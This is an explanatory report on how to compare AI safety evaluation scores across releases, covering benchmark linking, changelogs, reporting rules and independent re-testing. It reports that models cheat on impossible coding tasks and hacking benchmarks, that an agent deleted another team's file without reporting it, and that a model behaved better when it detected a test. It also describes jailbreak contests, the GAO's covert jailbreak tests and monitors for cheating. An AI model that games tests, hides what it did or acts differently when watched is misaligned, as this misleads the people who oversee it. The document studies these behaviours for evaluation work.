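P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

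- P is the expected score.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the test's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the test's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Take two tests with a slope of 1 and two models with abilities of 1 and 2:

| | Old test (b = 0) | New test (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
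| Old model (θ = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| New model (θ = 2) | 88% | 50% |

The new model is better on both tests. But if the old model's card reports only the old test and the new model's card reports only the new one, readers will see a fall from 73% to 50%.

Testers don't know the abilities and difficulties beforehand, so they work them out from the scores. If they give the old test a difficulty of 0, the old model's 73% on it corresponds to an ability of 1. That model's 27% on the new test then implies a difficulty of 2, and the new model's 50% on the new test implies an ability of 2. Without running the new model on the old test, testers can estimate that it would have scored 88%.

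The whole estimate depends on the old model's score on the new test. If some questions had leaked into that model's training data and raised its score to 35%, the test's calculated difficulty would drop from 2 to about 1.6, and the apparent improvement from 1 unit to about 0.6. Using several shared models makes such errors easier to spot, because the affected model's score will imply a different difficulty from the others.

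Shared questions can also link an old test to its replacement. If the new test keeps 200 questions from the old one, and the developer has saved each older model's results on those questions, the developer can compare new models with older ones without running the older ones again. The shared questions must not have leaked, and they must resemble the rest of the test.

Testers can check a link when they have both models' scores on both tests. In the invented example from the discussion of rerunning older models, the old model failed on 4% of the old test and 20% of the new one, and the new model failed on 15% of the new test. With equal slopes, the formula predicts that the new model will fail on 2.9% of the old test. Its actual rate was 2%. The mismatch could be due to chance, to different slopes, or to the new model having learned the old test too well.

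The formula also explains saturation. On the old test, models with abilities of 4 and 5 would score 98.2% and 99.3%. That gap of 1.1 points is smaller than its 95% margin of error, which is about 1.4 points with 500 separate questions for each model. On a test with a difficulty of 4, the same models would score 50% and 73%. A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a standard tool for this problem, a curve that shows how precisely a question measures ability at each level.

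### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method to many tests at once in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty using models tested on more than one of them. It can therefore cover a longer period than any single benchmark remains useful. Epoch AI developed the method with Google DeepMind researchers in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded. Epoch AI's plain-language account of the paper, published under the same title, compares a model's capability to a chess player's rating and a benchmark's difficulty to a chess puzzle's rating.

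Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the formula above, with the model's ECI score as the ability term. The software estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. It gives each model a score and a 90% interval. To set the scale, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Because of this difference, a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The gains of 20 and 47 points represent the same progress, so a reader who looked only at ARC-AGI would overestimate it.

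A model's ECI score can change after release even if the model does not, because Epoch AI occasionally updates the set of results and refits the scores. The scale is also arbitrary, and Epoch AI says it may revisit the two fixed points as it adds models and benchmarks. Anyone who quotes an ECI score in a model card should therefore give the date and recalculate older models' scores from the same fit.

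Anthropic and OpenAI have their own versions. According to the entry *Epoch AI* in a set of outside notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's version includes about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

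Anthropic uses its index to look for unusual jumps. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 4.8 fell exactly on the straight trend line, while Mythos was well off it. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without Anthropic's internal results. If Anthropic added benchmarks on which its newest models did especially well, the trend could become steeper, and readers would need to see the old and new fits side by side to notice.

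Going by the outline of Mowshowitz's review, the GPT-6.2 card presents OpenAI's version, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index, beside its assessment of AI self-improvement. Despite the shared name, the index's scores may not be on the same scale as Epoch AI's or Anthropic's. To share a scale, the three organisations would need enough models and benchmarks in common, and the same fixed points.

### Why safety is harder to put on one scale

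A single scale works best when a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. Even capability tests fit this pattern only roughly. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. The paper replaces the single scale with four.

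Safety results can move in opposite directions in the same release. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but less resistant to prompt injection. Mowshowitz suspects one decision caused both changes. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 to deal with hostile agents in business settings, noticed that this made the model less honest, and left the training out for Opus 4.8. A statistical model can't show whether Opus 4.8 is safer overall, because that depends on how much each problem matters to the user.

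The formula also assumes that a test is equally difficult for every model, which is wrong for attacks aimed at particular models, like the jailbreak prompts in the Astra card. And a difficulty estimated in March may be wrong by September if people have found better ways to use the same attack.

Many safety scores are also too close to 100% to link precisely. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation. Many models would fail that rule if only refusal tests were counted. If one model gives safe responses to 99.0% of 1,000 prompts and another to 99.5% of a different 1,000, the formula puts them 0.7 units apart when the slope is 1. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about −0.4 to 1.8, so the data don't show which model is safer.

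An average can also hide the most serious failure. A model's overall score may rise if it improves on nine kinds of harmful request but gets much worse at refusing help with biological weapons. In a capability index, strength in one subject can reasonably make up for weakness in another, but better answers about harassment do not make help with a weapon less dangerous.

Linking is still useful for safety tests if each scale is narrow. Dangerous-capability tests measure ability, so developers can often link them the same way as other capability tests, one subject at a time. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. For refusals, jailbreaks and conduct, it is safer to link each test only to its own replacement and to report the categories separately.

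### A practical design

A developer can build a test from a fixed core and a second part that it replaces at each release. The core contains prompts for risks that are likely to matter for years, and its grader and attack budget stay the same. Staff who train the models should not see the core. The second part contains recent attacks and new kinds of misuse. The developer also runs the previous model on this part, because otherwise the two models could not be compared on it.

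Eventually the core needs replacing. The schedule below includes a period of overlap, in which models take both versions.

| Model | Core, version 1 | Core, version 2 | Renewed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes, rerun when B is released | Sets A and B |
| B | Yes | Yes | Sets B and C |
| C | Yes | Yes | Sets C and D |
| D | No | Yes | Set D |

Models A, B and C were all run on both versions of the test, so an odd result from one of them is easier to detect. The overlap also lets readers distinguish a change in the test from a change in the models.

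The overlap should begin well before version 1 is saturated. If version 1 has 500 prompts and a slope of 1, a model that scores 73% has a 95% interval about 0.4 units wide on the ability scale. For a model that scores 99%, the interval is about 2 units wide, twice the gap between the two models in the earlier example. In August 2025, OpenAI published results for the same models on both its standard refusal test and the Production Benchmarks. The standard test was already so near saturation that this overlap could provide only a rough link.

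Old and new graders also need to be compared on the same responses. The developer can keep a few hundred human-labeled responses from several models and have each new grader score them before it replaces the old one. For tests of conduct, the developer can check for evaluation awareness by running some of the test's fixed items with and without a statement of what the test measures. If the effect of that statement grows from one release to the next, the fixed items are becoming less useful, even if scores on them are far from the maximum.

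Each replacement adds some error. If the link between two versions has a standard error of 1 point, and the errors are independent, four replacements give a standard error of 2 points. Bias in the same direction each time adds up faster, so a 1-point bias at each replacement becomes 4 points. A developer can limit these errors by replacing the core rarely, and by keeping one early model to run on every later version of the test, which checks the whole chain directly.

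## Recording changes in changelogs and meeting reporting rules

A developer that replaces part of a test at each release has to write down what it replaced, or readers of later cards won't know which scores they can compare. It needs an edit record, which lists corrections made to a card after publication, and a test history, which lists what changed in a test between one card and the next.

The changelogs at the front of Anthropic's cards mainly record edits to the cards, with a few entries about scoring. A developer has to edit a card that prints 5% where the developer's own data show 19%, even though the test hasn't changed. If the developer replaces a grader, the old card needs no edit because it still correctly reports the old grader's scores, but readers can no longer compare those scores directly with new ones.

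### Corrections to the Claude 4 card

Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a test that uses "impossible tasks". The model gets a coding task that has no honest solution, for example because one of the checks on the code contains a bug, and nobody tells the model about the problem. Anthropic counts how often the model cheats, for instance by writing code that just returns the expected answer. It runs the tasks with and without an instruction not to cheat.

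Anthropic originally reported that, with the instruction, Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time and Sonnet 4 10%. The correct figures were 19% and 7%. Anthropic first published them on August 5, in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, but didn't correct the original card until September 2, four weeks later.

The correction reversed the order of the two models, but Anthropic did not update the caption under the table. According to the caption, Opus 4 did best with the instruction and may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4, and the instruction cut cheating by a factor of more than 9 for Opus 4 and 4.5 for Sonnet 4. In the corrected table, the factors are about 2.7 for Opus 4 and 7.3 for Sonnet 4. When a developer corrects a score, it also needs to check every sentence based on that score.

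The error also affected comparisons with the next release. Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time with the instruction, which would have looked like more than a threefold increase over the original figure for Opus 4. In fact, the two models cheated at almost the same rate.

At the same time, Anthropic also found that the May card had shown the wrong scores for two of the five criteria in a biological-weapons test, which measures whether a model can get around the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic corrected the scores in the addendum. The changelog of the Claude 4 card doesn't mention the correction, though it does record edits as minor as changing a semicolon to a comma.

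A footnote to the corrected table also says that the rates without the instruction moved slightly because Anthropic had enlarged the test's sample. It doesn't give the old rates or either sample size.

### Later entries in Anthropic's changelogs

A correction can also change what readers think a score measures. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced a figure in the Claude Opus 4.5 card that showed results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The original figure gave scores on the public test set. The card stated that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training set, but the training data had drawn on both public sets. Training might therefore have inflated the original scores, and readers of the first version could not have known this from the card. The new figure gives scores on a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on.

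The changelog for Claude Opus 4.6 is longer and mixes several kinds of entry:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Full name of a computer-use test; capital letters in footnotes | Wording |
| February 10 | Score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, from 70.7% to 70.6% | Corrected number |
| February 10 | "All future models" became "all future frontier models" | Wording of a commitment |
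| February 17 | Score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, from 53.1% to 53.0% | Scoring |
| March 6 | Two BrowseComp scores, each down by 0.24 points | Scoring |

The "frontier" entry concerns Anthropic's promise in the Opus 4.5 card to write reports on the risk of sabotage by later models that were more capable than Opus 4.5. Taken alone, adding "frontier" narrows the promise, since a small model might outperform Opus 4.5 without counting as a frontier model. Anthropic said it was restoring the original wording. If the Opus 4.5 card already contained the word, Anthropic had misquoted itself and the edit did not narrow the promise.

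Anthropic handled this edit well. It printed the old and new phrases side by side, gave a reason and named the document where readers could check it. The first version of the card, from before the changelog, is still available at a separate address, so readers don't have to rely on the summary of the edits.

The two scoring entries come closest to a test history. After improving its method for detecting cheating, Anthropic found three more cases in Humanity's Last Exam and further cases in BrowseComp. It gave the scores before and after, so both count as explained changes under the definitions used here.

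Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent BrowseComp set-up. The card also includes a figure showing how the score rises with more computation, and the other points in that figure still depend on the old detection method. The changelog doesn't mention rechecking earlier models. A difference of 0.24 points hardly matters, but if a better detector removed several points from one model's score, the developer would need to run that detector on the other models too.

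### Where the changes to tests appear

Anthropic usually describes changes to its tests in the body of the next card. In the Opus 4.1 addendum, it reports that it extended its test of harmful requests to more policy areas and replaced a small share of the prompts. It also ran the test only in English, whereas the May version used several languages.

| Model | May 2025 test | August 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
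| Claude Opus 4 | 98.43% harmless | 97.27% harmless |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 98.76% harmless |

The rate of harmful responses fell by about a fifth, from 1.57% to 1.24%, according to the two cards' main figures, but by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%, on the August test. Anthropic ran Opus 4 again, so readers can see that the test had become harder for that model. They can't tell how much of the shift came from the new policy areas, the new prompts or the missing languages, and they wouldn't find any of this in a changelog.

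In the same addendum, Anthropic says it updated the program that runs its automated behavioural audits and slightly revised the criteria. It advises readers not to rely on the absolute scores, which depend heavily on the chosen scenarios, but considers the differences between models meaningful. This advice is sensible for a single card, but a reader comparing five would have to find five such passages and work out which changes affect the comparison.

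Anthropic already keeps a better history of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One entry covers a February 2026 goal to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The entry preserves the original wording and the target date of January 1, 2027, and records that Anthropic completed the goal on October 6, 2026 and removed it from the current list on October 19. A test history could use the same format, with the old protocol in place of the old goal.

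### Finding edits that nobody announced

Developers don't always announce edits to their model cards. In February 2025, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had removed a line from the GPT-4.5 card within hours of the model's release. The line had stated that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. TechCrunch linked to a copy of the earlier file, so readers could check the report. The deletion changed no test result, but readers use the word "frontier" to judge how much testing a model should have had.

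Google prints a "last updated" date on some Gemini model cards, so a reader with an older copy knows to look for differences. But the date alone doesn't show whether Google corrected a safety score or only a spelling mistake.

Outside trackers look for edits by saving copies of a document and comparing them. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that monitors the policies of more than 350 platforms, hashes each copy to check whether the file has changed. It then compares the texts sentence by sentence and publishes a summary.

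Counts of changed sentences can be misleading. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) lists 251 modified sentences, one added and one removed in a single update. Nearly all the modifications were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers. The important change was a new changelog section, which recorded a July 10 update on BrowseComp with instructions for reproducing the result through Anthropic's public API.

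ConductAtlas (2026) also logged a change to Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in August. Only one of the card's 70 "sentences" had changed, a list of links to Google's latest model cards, and the card's information about Gemini 3.1 Pro was the same.

A small count can equally hide an important edit. Adding "frontier" to Anthropic's commitment would count as one modified sentence, the same as deleting a stray space. Anyone who wants to track a card can avoid most of these problems:

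1. Save the file on release day and record its hash.
2. Download it again later. If the hash has changed, extract the text of both copies.
3. Remove page numbers, menus and lists of links, rejoin sentences that run across pages, and ignore differences in spacing.
4. Compare the numbers first, then the words that set the scope of a claim or promise, such as "all", "frontier", "final" and "unless".
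5. Check each difference against the developer's changelog.

ConductAtlas saved copies of the Sonnet 5 card on July 8 and July 14, so the edit could have been made at any time between those dates. It lists July 14 as the effective date, but that is when it detected the change. A tracker will also miss any edit that the developer makes and reverses between saves.

Trackers are useful for recording edits to model cards, but they can't supply a history of the tests. When a developer changes a grader for its next release, the old card and its hash stay the same.

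### What reporting standards ask for

Several groups have proposed standards for what a model card should contain. Most of these standards apply to each card separately, so a developer could follow them without explaining what had changed since the last card.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under the checklist, developers should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation method, the number of questions and the number of runs. If a model graded the answers, they should identify it and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders. The summary checklist has no question about changes since an earlier model card.

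McCaslin and colleagues note the closely related problem that developers sometimes modify published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. Their example is ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures. For its o3 card, OpenAI changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but scores on the new version can't be compared with published scores on the original.

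If two successive cards satisfied the checklist, a reader could find many of the changes by comparing the answers line by line, but wouldn't know how much each change had affected the scores. The checklist does ask for results under alternative test conditions, and a developer could meet that request by reporting the new model's score under the previous protocol.

Developers can't safely publish every test question about biological weapons, so McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that they omit such details from the model card, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the card. If a test has changed, the body could confirm how many questions the developer replaced and whether the new ones are similarly difficult.

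*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 68 papers to propose a shorter summary, in which the developer names the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for every test. When the researchers filled in a summary for OLMo 2 7B, an open-weight model, they could enter a safety score of 80.6 but no metric. If the next version scored 85, a reader with only the two summaries couldn't be sure that both scores measured the same thing.

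Their most useful proposal for corrections is a procedure for challenging a card. The developer would provide a form, name the team responsible for answering, and publish its criteria and deadlines. Confirmed mistakes would lead to a correction or another evaluation. Someone who noticed that the caption in the Claude 4 card contradicted its table would then know where to report it and when to expect an answer.

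*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to detecting changed tests. It describes a system that gathers published results and groups those for the same model, benchmark and metric. If two scores in a group differ by more than 5 points on a 100-point scale, the system flags them and lists the recorded differences in set-up, such as the temperature or the number of examples in the prompt.

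This check would have flagged the 18-point jump in GPT-5 Instant's emotional reliance score on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks between two model cards. But it could not have shown why the score jumped, because OpenAI didn't publish the settings that changed.

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed limit is a weakness because it doesn't account for chance. A 5-point difference on a test with 50 prompts is probably noise. On a refusal test where models score above 98%, a 1-point drop can mean that failures have doubled.

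The larger obstacle is missing data. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and developers filled in none. The system also has an optional field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, retired or replaced, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Even a standard with the right place for a test history can have little effect if developers don't fill it in.

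In November 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, its recommendations on how to design, run and report safety tests. It begins by explaining that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". If the claim refers to a set of tests, a developer that changes the set needs to state which version it used.

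Anthropic also reduces a safety test to whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. Both the input and what counts as the right thing can change between releases, so a test history has to cover the content policy and the grader as well as the prompts.

### What the law requires

Legal rules on frontier AI deal mainly with changes to a developer's safety policy and to its models, and much less with changes to tests.

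The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Dhar and colleagues note that Article 55 of the Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must maintain a safety policy, which the Code calls a framework, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. Each update to either document must include a changelog with a version number, the date, and an explanation of how and why the document changed.

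The Code requires a new version of the model report when something materially undermines the developer's case that the model's risks are acceptable. Further training, access to new tools, or developments that cast serious doubt on the validity of earlier evaluations can do this. For example, a developer might have to revise the report if it discovered that its grader had missed many dangerous answers. But the Code does not clearly require a developer that writes a harder test for its next model to publish the effect on older scores. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

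California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a developer makes a material change to its published safety framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

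SB 53 doesn't require developers to explain how those assessments differ from earlier ones, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knowingly compared scores from two different tests and presented the difference as a reduction in catastrophic risk could conceivably break this rule. The rule doesn't cover most refusal tests, because the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage.

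New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature originally passed went further on tests, and would have required developers to keep records of specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. An investigator could have used these records to work out how a test had changed, though the public would not necessarily have seen them.

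| | Change to the safety policy | Change to the model | Change to a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Changelog with reasons, version and date | Updated report and changelog if the change undermines the case for acceptable risk | No general duty; an update may be due if earlier evaluations prove unsound |
| California's SB 53 | New version and reasons within 30 days of a material change | New transparency report for a substantial modification | No specific duty |

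A developer can therefore comply with both sets of rules and still leave readers unable to compare its cards. A reader who finds a changed threshold carefully recorded in a policy changelog may also wrongly assume that the developer would have recorded a changed grader just as carefully.

### A filled-in changelog entry

The entry below covers an invented test in which an agent receives 600 harmful requests. The developer has replaced the grader and a quarter of the prompts, and is about to release Model 4.

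| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test and version | Agent Misuse, version 2 to version 3 |
| Date of change | October 1, 2026 |
| First card affected | Model 4, October 2026 |
| What changed | 150 of the 600 prompts; the grader, from snapshot G1 to snapshot G2 |
| What stayed the same | Definition of a failure, mix of categories, one attempt per prompt, tools, reasoning effort, filters off |
| Why | The 150 prompts had appeared on a public website. G1 wrongly flagged 8 of 300 acceptable responses that staff had labelled by hand; G2 flagged 3 |
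| Models run on version 3 | Model 3, snapshot of March 10, 2026; Model 4, snapshot of September 15, 2026 |
| Model not run on version 3 | Model 2, because its tools no longer work; G2 has rescored its saved responses |
| Are older results comparable? | Not with version 3. Models 2, 3 and 4 are comparable on the version 2 prompts as scored by G2, apart from any effect of the leaked prompts |

The developer publishes the scores with the entry. They are failure rates, so lower is better.

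| Model | Version 2 prompts, old grader | Version 2 prompts, new grader | Version 3 prompts, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 11.0% | 8.0% | – |
| Model 3 | 6.0% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Model 4 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 7.0% |

On version 3, Model 4's failure rate is 2 percentage points lower than Model 3's. Without the entry, a reader would compare the 6.0% in Model 3's card with the 7.0% in Model 4's card and conclude that the new model was slightly worse. If both models fail on 34 prompts, only Model 3 fails on 20 and only Model 4 fails on 8, the 95% interval for the 2-point difference is about 0.3 to 3.7 points. The developer should publish these counts too.

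The middle column separates the effects of the two changes. For Model 3, the new grader lowers the failure rate by 1.5 points, and the new prompts then raise it by 4.5 points. A developer that has saved the responses can produce the middle column with little work, since it only has to grade them again. If the developer had changed the prompts and the grader together and published only the first and last columns, readers would see a net rise of 3 points and might think that both changes had small effects.

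The "what stayed the same" row prevents a common misunderstanding. When a changelog leaves out the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the number stayed the same or the developer forgot to report a change. The row also gives staff a list to check before they publish.

The entry should appear in the new card and in a permanent history of the test, with a link from each older card that contains version 2 scores. Otherwise someone who opens Model 3's card a year later will see the 6.0% with no warning. If the developer can't rerun an older model, it should still publish the rest of the entry and write "effect unknown" in place of the missing scores. Readers would then know not to compare the cards, even though they couldn't correct for the change.

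## Having outsiders repeat the tests

Even a complete changelog is the developer's own account of its tests, so readers may want confirmation from someone who doesn't sell the model. People use "independent evaluation" to mean at least four activities, and each provides different evidence about progress.

| What the outsider does | What it can show about progress | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
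| Repeats the developer's test | Whether the published scores are accurate, if the outsider runs both the old and new models | Flaws in the test itself |
| Runs its own test on several developers' models | Whether newer models do better on a test that no developer controls | Risks outside the test, and the effect of the outsider's own changes to it |
| Reviews the developer's evidence | Whether the developer's conclusion follows from that evidence | Anything the developer left out |
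| Works inside the company | How the developer chose and changed its tests, including results it didn't publish | Little, in principle, but readers may not see the evidence |

METR runs its own tests, reviews Anthropic's risk reports and has staff working inside the company, so a statement that METR "evaluated" a model could refer to very different amounts of checking.

### Repeating a published test

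To repeat a test from a model card, an outsider needs its prompts, grader and settings, and the same version of the model. Developers seldom publish all of these for safety tests, so outsiders can rarely repeat one exactly. Reuel and colleagues found that even where a developer and an outsider had both published scores, most of the settings that might explain a difference between them were missing.

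Academic jailbreak tests are easier to repeat. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated tests of Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak method, and separated the effect of its settings from the effect of its extra attempts.

Tests of hacking ability are a less exact example. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark and audited every run for cheating, such as searching the web for published solutions. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all runs passed by cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier looked for models that solved tasks in Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, by finding answers online. It identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it examined. Kouremetis puts the cheating rate NIST found at 0.3% of logs.

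The two audits could both be right even though their results differ about fifty-fold, because Kouremetis tested a different set of models and also counted as cheating those that read the answer from files in the test's own software. Cheating still matters for comparisons over time, because if a new model cheats more than its predecessor, its pass rate will overstate how much its hacking skills have improved. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic reported near-100% pass rates on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 without an audit for cheating.

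Kouremetis also shows that an outsider has to copy the test very closely. Stricter warnings against cheating reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although a warning made four models cheat more often. Someone who repeated the tasks with a slightly different warning could get quite different scores.

Even an exact repeat of a test will not give identical numbers. Suppose a developer reports failures on 4% of 500 prompts and an outsider gets 6%. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the difference is 2 points with a 95% interval of −0.7 to 4.7, so chance could explain it. To confirm an improvement, the outsider also has to test the older model, which may no longer be available.

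A developer that wants to keep its prompts secret could let an outsider draw some at random and run them privately. In the changelog example, Model 4 failed on 7% of 600 prompts. A random sample of 100 of those prompts would give a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 12%. This would reveal a true failure rate of 20%, but the outsider would need the whole set to confirm Model 4's 2-point lead over Model 3. Regrading the developer's saved responses takes less work and requires no access to the model, but it checks only the grader.

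### One test for several developers' models

An outsider that writes its own test doesn't need the developer's prompts. Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of such tests, on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan says it tests each new model release and publishes every result. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

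*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it. Across 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

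The score is the average of the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 percentage points. That could explain the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 4.1% according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), but not the gap between the top and bottom of the list. Fable's low score also calls for some caution, because peralice found that the model cheated much less when a line in the prompt revealed that it was being tested.

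The tracker can show progress if readers compare suitable models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the difference may reflect the type of model as well as the generation, because Google uses the name "Flash" for its faster, cheaper models. The benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse cover more models (54 each), which makes it easier to find a close predecessor. However, they measure the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds, so they reveal little about how well a model resists someone who keeps trying.

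How Gray Swan handles new versions of its benchmarks will matter more as the tracker ages. Because the test items are private, outsiders can't compare an old set with a new one. They will need a version number beside every score, and scores for some older models on each new version. Gray Swan has also supplied tests or attackers for OpenAI's and Anthropic's model cards. A tracker that ranks these companies should disclose any payments and any access they have had to its methods, although supplying this work is not evidence of favouritism.

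A shared test can also be a contest. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) and the UK's AISI ran a month-long public competition to make 22 anonymous models misbehave. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Everyone attacked the models in the same month without knowing their names, so the results were a reasonable way to compare those models with each other. A second contest a year later would attract different people with better techniques, so its success rate could be compared with 3.4% only if the organisers included some of the original models.

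### Government tests over time

Government institutes have compared successive models since at least 2024. That autumn, the American and British institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and compared it with the June version of the same model and two OpenAI models. They named the exact snapshots and gave every model the same number of attempts and messages.

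The institutes nevertheless warned that the results could not be used to compare capabilities reliably. They had tuned their software mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, which could put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. This matters less when comparing the two Sonnets with each other. The error bars also show one standard error instead of a 95% interval. If two bars of equal length just touch, the scores differ by about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, less than the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

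AISI has since used one method across several generations of models, giving seven models the same budget for the simulated network attack. The rise in completed steps from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 is good evidence that models are getting better at carrying out cyberattacks, because the developers controlled neither the tasks nor the budget. The increase in the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find jailbreaks is weaker evidence that safeguards have improved, because that time also depends on the testers.

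UK AISI has also used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its hacking tests. The monitor reads a model's reasoning and actions and labels any step that breaks the rules. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If AISI improves the monitor again for the next generation of models, it will have to rerun the new version on the old transcripts. Even then, a model whose reasoning reveals less could cheat just as often and be caught less often. Outside testers face the same problems as developers. METR faced them when it revised its task suite.

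The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how investigators posed as ordinary customers and asked for help with violent attacks or sabotage. All four chatbots refused at first. The investigators then improvised, using common techniques for getting round safeguards. In less than 12 hours per chatbot, they obtained information that GAO judged viable for planning an attack. The investigators also consulted outside specialists and checked some of the details in person.

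The tests are strong evidence that the safeguards could fail against a patient person without special access. They also show that the result depends heavily on the unit of measurement. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the exercise and found that three fell short of its current policy, a pass rate of 99.1%. GAO instead judged what the investigators had obtained by the end of the conversations, and by that measure the safeguards had failed.

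But the tests cover only one point in time, with no earlier round for comparison, and the companies have changed their products since the spring. GAO also tried each chatbot on only one of two scenarios and did not publish which result belonged to which company. It could track changes over time by repeating the tests with the same scenarios, stopping rule and definition of success, and reporting how long each attempt took. It would still need similar investigators each time, and would have to allow for the public knowing more about how to get round safeguards.

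### Reviewing the developer's evidence

A reviewer reads the developer's argument and judges whether the evidence supports it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. With only the report, reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning, but they can't check whether someone copied a score wrongly or whether a test has become easier since the last report, unless Anthropic mentions it.

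Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to its pre-publication feedback but changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but a developer with a veto could allow publication of only the favourable ones, which affects what readers can infer from a series of reviews. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and METR published a critical review in May.

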